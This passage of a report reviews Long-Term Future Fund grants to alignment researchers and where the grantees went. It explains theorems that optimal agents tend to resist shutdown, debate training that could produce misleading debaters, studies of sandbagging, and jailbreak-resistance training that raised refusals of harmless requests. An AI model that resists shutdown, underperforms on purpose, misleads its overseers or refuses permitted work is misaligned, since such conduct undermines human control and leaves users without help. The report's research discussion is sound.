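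The fund made its second grant to Turner in January 2020 but did not report it until September. Habryka wrote in the fund's report that he still had doubts about the approach, but was now more confident that Turner knew about its philosophical problems and "substantially more open" to the possibility that it would yield something interesting. He also argued that it is generally more valuable to pursue a promising idea that many people doubt than one already known to be good, because someone else would probably pursue the latter. He barely investigated the third application, in 2021, because the case for it had hardly changed.

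#### The power-seeking theorems

The second grant paid for research into why an agent might seek power whatever its goal. For example, imagine an agent that must choose between two doors, with one outcome behind the first and two behind the second. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies behind the second door two times in three. If the first door stands for being switched off, and staying on keeps 99 other outcomes within reach, then staying on is the best choice for 99 out of 100 such random goals.

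Turner proved in general that, for agents that plan far ahead, the best plan for most goals, in a precise sense of "most", keeps more options open. This fits an old worry in the field that a capable AI system would resist being switched off even if nobody had given it a wish to survive.

The theorems are about optimal plans, though, and training does not usually produce an agent that plans optimally for its reward. It also does not pick the agent's goal at random from all possible goals. Turner came to think that readers were treating a result about optimal planners as a forecast about neural networks. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka said the overly academic presentation had led people to overestimate what the theorems showed. He thought Turner regretted the presentation too, and said he had often seen this happen when researchers wrote partly to make their field look respectable.

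Turner later answered part of the objection. With his supervisor, Prasad Tadepalli, he dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal and required only that it be retargetable, meaning that changing some of its settings would make it pursue different outcomes. The result covers many more systems, but to apply it to a real one, a researcher must still show that training does not favour the settings under which the agent accepts being switched off.

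#### Shard theory and steering vectors

From 2022 Turner worked with Quintin Pope and others on shard theory, a different account of what training does. In this theory, reward strengthens whatever computations came just before it. A child who reaches for a glass of juice and enjoys it becomes more likely to reach for juice the next time it sees a glass, but does not thereby start trying to maximise the reward signals in its brain. A learner gradually builds up many such influences, or "shards", each active in certain situations, and its behaviour depends on which of them prevail.

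A sufficiently capable system might resolve the competition between its shards in favour of one consistent goal, and the older worries about power-seeking would then return. Supporters of shard theory reply that the existing shards would shape that goal, so what the system learned early on would still matter. Nobody has yet been able to test this on a system capable enough for the question to arise.

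Turner's team looked for competing influences in a small network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When the team put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team recorded the network's internal activity with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference while the network was running, and the network largely ignored the cheese. The team also changed what the language model GPT-2-XL wrote by adding the difference between its activity on two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate". Researchers call these differences steering vectors. *Alex Turner*, a profile on the website of the MATS programme, where he did some of this work, describes them as a "now-staple technique".

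The fund spent about $515,000 on this second direction, including $220,000 in grants to Turner. Besides funding Turner and his team, it gave Logan Smith $40,000 to study shard theory and David Udell $100,000 for a year with the group, which called itself Team Shard. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn the steering research into academic papers. The managers' one serious worry about this last grant was that better steering could make AI models easier to sell and so speed up the development of more capable ones (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). Linchuan Zhang guessed that they had made the right decision.

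Habryka liked the steering vectors but was still not excited about shard theory when he recommended the $220,000. But he thought the grants to Turner were "probably among the best grants the LTFF has made in recent years". Turner had got more insight than Habryka expected from approaches that Habryka had often thought would lead nowhere. Habryka considered it more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he could have predicted.

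His rule of thumb for setting the stipend was to pay 30% less than industry would. He hoped this was enough to keep talented people from leaving for companies, but too little to attract people who mainly wanted a salary without supervision. He also thought self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees, to cover costs such as health insurance. According to the database entry, the stipend was on the high side for the fund, but was justified by what Turner could have earned in the private sector.

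Turner is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to his MATS profile. In posts from November 2025, Turner (2025) described training Google's Gemini models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. One method cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

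### John Wentworth

Wentworth received his first grant in November 2019 to work on a theory of abstraction, which he wanted to check against real systems as he developed it. He had attended a summer programme at MIRI, where researchers liked the directions he proposed. Habryka wrote in the fund's report that one of his main reasons for supporting the grant was that Wentworth was posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and several leading researchers were responding to them in detail.

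The next grant, in 2021, was for tools to test what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth conjectures that, for most things in the world, only a small summary matters from far enough away. A litre of air, for example, contains more than 10²² molecules, but their exact positions don't help predict how the air will affect a thermometer across the room, because collisions scramble that information almost at once. Only the number of molecules, their total energy and the volume they fill matter, and these determine the temperature and pressure. He also conjectures that ordinary human concepts are summaries of this kind. If so, very different minds, including AI systems, would arrive at the same concepts.

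In EA Funds' May 2021 report, Hubinger said his favourite of Wentworth's posts was "Alignment By Default", which argues that if human concepts are natural in this sense, a trained model has a real chance of using much the same concepts and turning out aligned without any special effort. Hubinger did not expect Wentworth's tests to change his mind much about how likely this was, and was more interested in what they might teach researchers about how models work internally. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, both at MIRI, also thought highly of Wentworth. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, a fifth scored it lower, and the sixth did not score it.

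The hypothesis could easily fail for human values, where it matters most. Two observers who care about different things may need different summaries of the same object, and there may be no compact summary of what people value. An AI system could also fully understand a human value without acting on it.

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell on "natural latents" addresses the problem of different observers. A latent is a variable that an observer infers from data, and it is natural if it meets two conditions. First, once an observer knows the variable, the parts of the system give no further information about each other. Second, the observer can work out the variable from any one part. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both. An observer can determine it from either half of the container, and, once they know it, can learn almost nothing more from the molecules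 on the left about those on the right.

Suppose that Alice's variable meets the first condition and Bob's meets the second. When Alice's variable is known, the two halves of the system are independent. But Bob can calculate his variable from either half alone and always gets the same answer. Two independent quantities are certain to agree only if neither varies. So once Alice's variable is known, Bob's is fixed, and Alice can calculate it from hers. If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept under different names.

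Wentworth and Lorell also have approximate versions of this result, which they need because real systems seldom meet the conditions exactly. The result does not show that human values or the concepts inside a language model are natural latents, and experiments would have to test that. It also does not help with an AI system that shares a human concept but is indifferent to it.

The $50,000 grant at the end of 2021 was for whatever research Wentworth thought best. The managers referred it to a private funder because, Bergal and colleagues explain, such an open-ended grant might have paid for work that a charity can't support. The managers intended to make similar grants from the fund in future. The fund's largest grant to Wentworth was $180,000 in September 2022, which the April 2023 report describes in only one line.

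The managers' confidence in Wentworth also benefited other people. One was his apprentice, Aysajan Eziz, who received $45,000 to learn to solve "problems-we-don't-understand". Wentworth and Hubinger were both mentors in SERI MATS when the fund gave it $316,000 in June 2022. The following spring Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, recommended $167,480 for four researchers without an established record, partly because Wentworth had given them a strong reference. Wentworth did not join a laboratory, and in 2025 he was still working on natural latents with Lorell.

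### Vanessa Kosoy

Habryka admitted in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) that he had never fully understood Kosoy's research agenda when he recommended her first grant. He relied on references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Almost all of them thought her approach was worth pursuing and that she should get the money, though not all thought it was the most promising in the field. Habryka knew some of her other research and admired her criticism of other people's work. He was more excited about this grant than about any other in the round, because he had rarely found technical researchers he wanted to fund.

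By the second grant, he had still not met anyone who could explain Kosoy's agenda to him fairly simply. He had heard that the best introduction was her interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk that the fund also supported. He guessed that her work would expose confusions in how researchers expect machine intelligence to work, but warned that he did not much trust this guess. MIRI, whose researchers had vouched for Kosoy in 2020, paid the other half of her stipend. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal listed Kosoy, but not Turner or Wentworth, among the grantees who stood out to her.

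Kosoy's agenda takes its name from learning theory, the mathematics of what one can guarantee about a system that learns from experience. A typical guarantee puts a limit on regret, the gap between the reward the system receives and the reward it would have received if it had known its environment from the start. Kosoy wants to express what makes an AI system safe as guarantees of this sort, and then prove which designs satisfy them.

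The usual guarantees for an agent that reasons with probabilities assume that one of its hypotheses describes the world completely and correctly. No real agent can have such a hypothesis, because the world is larger than the agent and contains it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, every second digit in an endless string might be 0, while the rest follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to compute. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs probabilities for all the digits, but an infra-Bayesian agent can use the set of all probability distributions in which every second digit is 0, which leaves the other digits open.

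It then chooses the action that does best in the worst case, judging each action by the distribution in the set least favourable to it. Suppose a bet pays 1 if the agent wins, and the agent knows only that its chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.6. In the worst case the bet is worth 0.3, so the agent prefers a guaranteed payment of 0.4. A Bayesian who considered every chance in that range equally likely would value the bet at 0.45 and prefer the bet.

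Learning from evidence is harder with a set of distributions than with one. If the agent updated each distribution in the usual way, it might abandon a plan it had correctly judged best at the start. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach two numbers to each distribution. The first measures how strongly that distribution had predicted the evidence, and the second is what the agent would have earned if events had gone differently.

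An agent that always plans for the worst could be too timid to be useful. If its set includes worlds where every action ends in disaster, all its choices look equally bad. In Kosoy's approach, the agent considers many hypotheses, each a set, and learns which ones fit. If it found that its chance of winning the bet was at least 0.45, it would take the bet. This works only if the agent can recover from the mistakes it makes while learning. Finding guarantees for a world where some mistakes are permanent is one of the agenda's hardest problems.

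These agents are also still far from the neural networks that companies build. Kosoy writes in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal on the funding site Manifund, that the theory will "ultimately" allow researchers to prove that alignment methods work under clearly stated assumptions. The appeal was for money to hire a third researcher at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, the small group where she pursues the agenda, but it raised nothing. The LTFF had helped at least one other person enter the area, giving Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism before joining SERI MATS.

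### Whether a funder has to believe in the direction

Habryka's grants to Turner are good evidence that a manager can pick a productive researcher while doubting the research, but weaker evidence that his doubts were mistaken. Other researchers took up Turner's steering vectors, but he developed those after moving on from impact measures, and Habryka liked the steering vectors from the start. Turner was already a doctoral student with a teaching income in 2019, so he might have done the same work a few terms later without the first grant.

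In all three cases, the managers relied on people who believed in the research direction, so they could make the grant without a view of their own. Researchers whom Habryka trusted liked impact measures, and people at MIRI vouched for both Wentworth and Kosoy. This approach is only as reliable as the judgement of the people consulted. Google DeepMind hired Turner and other researchers have used steering vectors, which provides some check on his work from outside the fund's circle. The belief that Wentworth's and Kosoy's theories are valuable still depends mostly on a small group of researchers who share their taste for mathematics.

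The fund later adopted a rule that would have helped all three. Zhang and colleagues write that the managers leaned towards funding a project when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, because they thought a single enthusiast was more likely to find an exceptional project than a committee in mild agreement. Habryka was enthusiastic about Turner as a researcher, and this proved useful because Turner changed direction. Wentworth and Kosoy have kept to the programmes they began with. If natural abstraction or the learning-theoretic agenda turns out to be a dead end, their ability will not have protected the fund's money as Turner's did, so a funder has more reason to ask whether the direction is right when backing researchers like them.

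## Where the other grantees went

Turner, Wentworth and Kosoy publish widely and received some of the fund's largest grants to individuals, so their careers are easy to follow. Most other recipients got less money and attention. In June 2021 Nuño Sempere tried to find out what an early group of them had achieved. Ozzie Gooen, an early grantee, suggested the exercise.

### Sempere's evaluation

Sempere looked at the grants from November 2018 and April 2019, whose recipients had by then had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and consulted few other people, because he wanted most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time. The 23 grants he judged paid for videos, community spaces and forecasting as well as alignment research.

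| Sempere's verdict | Money | Share of money | Grants | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 | 22% | 6 | 26% |
| Met expectations | $147,250 | 18% | 5 | 22% |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 10% | 3 | 13% |
| Failed | $110,000 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 36% | 6 | 26% |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest.

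Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. Part of him found this disappointing, though he thought it might be about right for hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for a few large successes. But the top two rows of his table make up 48% of the grants and 40% of the money, and he did not show how he reached 30 to 40%. If his total included the five grants he had not judged, the successes would be 39% of the grants and 33% of the money.

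The six grants with very little information matter more, because the success rate would be 74% if all of them went well. Sempere had at first taken a lack of information online as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published only two individual verdicts, and neither concerns alignment research. Robert Miles, who received $39,000 for videos about alignment, did better than expected, with his average views rising from about 20,000 to 107,000. A community centre in Moscow did as well as expected. Sempere showed the other verdicts to some of the managers but kept them from the public, because he thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks and a bad public verdict could hurt them, especially if it was wrong. His figures therefore can't show whether Alex Zhu's bets on little-known theorists did better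 or worse than the rest.

He did find that people with experience of the kind of work they proposed had done significantly better. This suggested to him a model in which people first do the work for free to show that they can, and get paid later. He said the model had tradeoffs but did not list them. One is that only people with savings or another income can afford the unpaid stage.

The fund later made some grants of this kind. In October 2023 it gave Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas $14,880 each for research they had already done on Goodhart's law. Two months later it gave Kwa $75,000 for six months of independent research.

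### Jobs at research organisations

Adam Shimi received his $60,000 partly to look for a job, and he found one within about a year. Conjecture, a venture-backed London company, named him among its early staff when it announced its launch in April 2022, and described him as previously an independent researcher. The grant helped support him until he found work, as Adam Gleave had intended, though Shimi found money tight and had to ask for more.

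After two years of grants for research on AI forecasting, Tegan McCaslin joined the core team of the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops better ways to make and use predictions. In August 2024 the institute published *Conditional Trees*, a report with McCaslin as first author. For the report, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts on AI risk to draw up branching sets of questions whose answers would most help a forecaster with a larger question. Her co-authors included Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, who had received $200,000 from the LTFF in 2021 for a forecasting tournament on existential risks.

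McCaslin now had the senior colleagues Oliver Habryka had hoped she would find, and an organisation to circulate her work, which Daniel Eth had thought she lacked. The grants had kept her working on the same subject until then. But she had worked at AI Impacts before the fund gave her any money, so she might have reached a similar post without the grants.

Anson Ho received much less: the fund gave him $4,800 in late 2021 to spend three months studying how suddenly AI might become far more capable. He had just graduated in physics from St Andrews, and he worked with Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, the staff page of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, listed him as a researcher in April 2026. The grant let him try the kind of question he now works on when he was new to the field, though it can't explain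 his career by itself.

#### Joe Collman and debate

Joe Collman's first grant was $10,000 in November 2019 for a solo project guided by David Krueger, an alignment researcher. Habryka recommended it mostly because of referrals, and also because he trusted Krueger to know what was worth working on. Collman wanted to learn the field and explore debate between AI systems as a way of supervising them. The method's designers hope that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, which would let a judge who couldn't find the answer alone still pick the honest debater.

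If both debaters do best by misleading the judge, training them to win will produce misleading debaters. Collman proposed splitting a debater into separate agents and putting one of them behind a "veil of ignorance", a term from political philosophy for deciding without knowing which position one will occupy. He argued that this led to better equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Gleave found the idea promising when he recommended the third grant, according to Bergal and colleagues. He was also glad that Collman had added a new problem with debate to the literature, although he thought debate faced more pressing problems.

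Collman later ran the technical side of MATS's extension programme in London, and by 2025 he was a researcher on MIRI's technical governance team. He writes on his LessWrong profile that he does not expect research on debate, or on supervising more capable AI systems generally, to do much to reduce existential risk from AI. He adds that he may be wrong.

Collman is the clearest case of a grantee coming to doubt the research the fund had paid for. His doubts do not mean the grants were wasted, since finding a flaw in a popular method helps other people decide whether to pursue it. But Gleave had been willing to wait for results, and Collman no longer expects this line of research to produce much.

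### New organisations

David Manheim founded ALTER, a longtermist organisation in Israel. In late 2021 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wanted to work with him but could not pay him, so the fund gave him $70,000. Bergal and colleagues say the grant was for six months of work on biological risks and policy, and for founding ALTER. Habryka did not examine the grant closely because the institute would have been happy to pay for Manheim's time.

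Lisa Thiergart learned empirical alignment research at MATS, where she worked on steering vectors with Turner, her mentor. MIRI hired her as research manager in the summer of 2023, and in February 2024 she founded its technical governance team, which Collman later joined. Her MATS mentor profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, describes her next venture, a standard for data centres secure enough to withstand attack by a nation state. Her team is working with leading AI companies to build mock data centres to test the standard.

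Little of this can be credited to the $40,000 grant she shared with Monte MacDiarmid, because they had already finished the main steering research and posted it on LessWrong. The grant mostly paid for rewriting the research for academic readers, with help from outside writers, and led to two preprints. When Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported on the grant in 2024, they thought neither preprint had yet appeared in a journal or at a conference.

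After receiving support as a newcomer, Thiergart mentored David Abecassis at MATS, where he studied competition between the United States and China. He too joined MIRI's governance team.

### Sparse autoencoders and Anthropic

Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham produced perhaps the most influential research among the grants of 2023 and 2024. They worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading a network neuron by neuron tells a researcher little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that tries to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. If x is the activity at one point in the network, the autoencoder looks for directions dᵢ and strengths fᵢ that make

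‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

as small as possible. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Each direction that survives ideally stands for one thing that a person can recognize, such as a language or a topic.

By 2024 the fund had paid Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and he had moved from shard theory to this work. Cunningham, the first author of the team's paper, received $35,923 in October 2023 to finish a draft and continue the research. Anthropic published similar research around the same time. Linchuan Zhang ranked the two efforts together among the most meaningful advances in AI safety that year, though he noted that he was no expert.

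A senior figure in technical AI safety read Zhang's draft and strongly disagreed. This person thought Anthropic's results, unlike the independent team's, gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found the argument plausible but could not tell whether it was right. He also believed Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to study sparse autoencoders, though he did not name them.

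If he is right, a company with its own team working on the problem thought these people worth hiring. That is better evidence of their ability than praise from the fund that paid them. The fund's managers then raised their standard for interpretability grants, partly because other funders and employers had entered the field.

### Degrees, small experiments and theory

The managers did not always regard independence as the better option. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, Zhu argued in 2019 that Stag Lynn, who had won a gold medal in Latvia's mathematics olympiad, would do more good by spending a year building his skills than by finishing his undergraduate degree. By 2023 the managers saw more advantages in a degree. They gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's at Stanford after comparing him with MATS graduates who were just good enough to fund. They expected him to get less mentoring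 in alignment, but thought a master's student faced less personal risk than an independent researcher, because universities offer more company and better safeguards for mental health.

Mukobi told the fund that the money let him spend time on research and coursework instead of part-time jobs. He published several papers, four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to accepted him, and he finished early enough that he did not need the whole grant. He had strong grades and had led Stanford's student alignment group before he applied, so he would probably have done well without the grant, though more slowly.

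Joshua Clymer's grant is easier to connect to a result because it paid directly for an experiment. He received $1,500 to rent processors for his first technical project, which tested whether a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, would still favour answers that follow instructions when the tasks got harder. He trained the reward models on data from a non-expert and had an expert check the results. In a discouraging but useful result, the models tended to favour answers that resembled ordinary internet text over answers that followed the instructions.

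Zhang and colleagues highlighted Mukobi, Clymer, Smith and Thiergart in their report and warned that such grants were probably not representative of the average grant. Another 38 grantees from the same eleven months, who received $1.3 million in total, asked the fund to anonymise its reports on them or to leave them out.

Theoretical work is harder to assess, even when the researcher is named. Daniel Demski's $30,000 grant in November 2019 was mainly for a paper on why a rational agent should act as if it had probabilities. He and his collaborators began with an agent that has preferences among its actions in each possible world, then used standard axioms to turn each world's preferences into numbers called utilities.

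Suppose there are two possible worlds. Action A is worth 3 in the first and 1 in the second, B is worth 1 and 3, and C is worth 1 in both. The agent should reject C because A is at least as good in both worlds and better in the first. If the worlds have weights p and 1 − p, A scores 1 + 2p and B scores 3 − 2p, so A is best when p is above one half, B is best when p is below one half, and C is never best. An agent that avoids actions like C therefore behaves as if it had assigned probabilities to the worlds. The complete class theorem in statistics extends this result to far more general cases, and Demski hoped that using it would make at least one of the usual axioms unnecessary.

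The project had begun in discussions at a MIRI summer programme in 2018, and a very rough draft existed when Demski applied. Even if the paper was finished, MIRI would therefore deserve some of the credit along with the fund. Few people could judge the paper, and a quick search like Sempere's would provide almost no evidence of its worth.

### Careers after MATS

The fund made a grant to the MATS programme in 2022 and also paid many of its graduates to continue work they had begun there. The fund's report for May 2023 to March 2024 lists at least 13 such grants to graduates, together worth about $410,000. Teunis van der Weij, for example, received $30,458 to study sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Arjun Panickssery received $34,100 to study whether language models recognise their own writing.

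Several of these grants supported work in the MATS extension that followed the early 2024 programme. MATS surveyed the extension's 36 participants about five months later. Three quarters had published something, if only a blog post or some code, and about 43% of the whole group had had work accepted by a conference. Sixty-one per cent were working full-time on AI safety, and a third were doing independent research.

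The longer-term figures look good but come from the people most likely to report success. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78% of respondents from the first four programmes were working on alignment in early to mid 2024, either at an organisation or independently. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share would be 36% if nobody else had stayed in the field. In its call for 2026 applicants, MATS said that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety or security and about a tenth had co-founded start-ups. One of these start-ups, Timaeus, received $100,000 from the LTFF in 2024 towards staff pay.

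*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post from May that gathers what others have published about hiring, urges caution about applying the 80% figure elsewhere. MATS is prestigious and probably places its graduates better than most programmes. It is also highly selective, so many of its graduates might have entered the field without it, whether or not they later received a grant.

In a late 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents credited the programme with improving their technical or research skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a reference from a mentor (MATS, 2026). MATS warns that the respondents were probably its more successful and engaged alumni. A stipend gives a researcher time to build skills, but someone working alone has to find contacts and references some other way.

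### Research without an institution

Many of the people who did well on these grants worked with other researchers, even though they had no employer. Cunningham and Smith worked in a team, Krueger guided Collman, Gates worked with Ho, and Turner mentored Thiergart. This became more common in the later grants. Bilal Chughtai received $48,084 for a project that Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, would supervise, and then $42,460 to work with the computer scientist David Bau. Zachary Furman's $40,000 paid for six months in a research group at the University of Melbourne. The grants replaced an institution's salary, but the grantees still had supervision, so their results do little to refute Gleave's view that it is hard to be productive in isolation.

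Supervision has since become the scarcer of the two. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that AI safety organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Employers therefore hire very selectively and look for people who can contribute with little guidance. The supply of juniors keeps growing, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in technical research in 2026.

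Independent work may help someone in this market because it lets them show that they can choose a problem and finish it on their own. But it is a harsh test for beginners, since those who most need guidance are the least likely to get it, whether or not they work independently.

Nobody has compared the fund's grantees with applicants it narrowly refused, which would be the best way to learn how much difference the money made. The careers that can be traced show that capable people can do useful research outside an institution for a year or two, usually with a mentor or collaborators. They provide much less evidence about working alone for longer, because Shimi, McCaslin, Collman and Thiergart all took jobs when they could.
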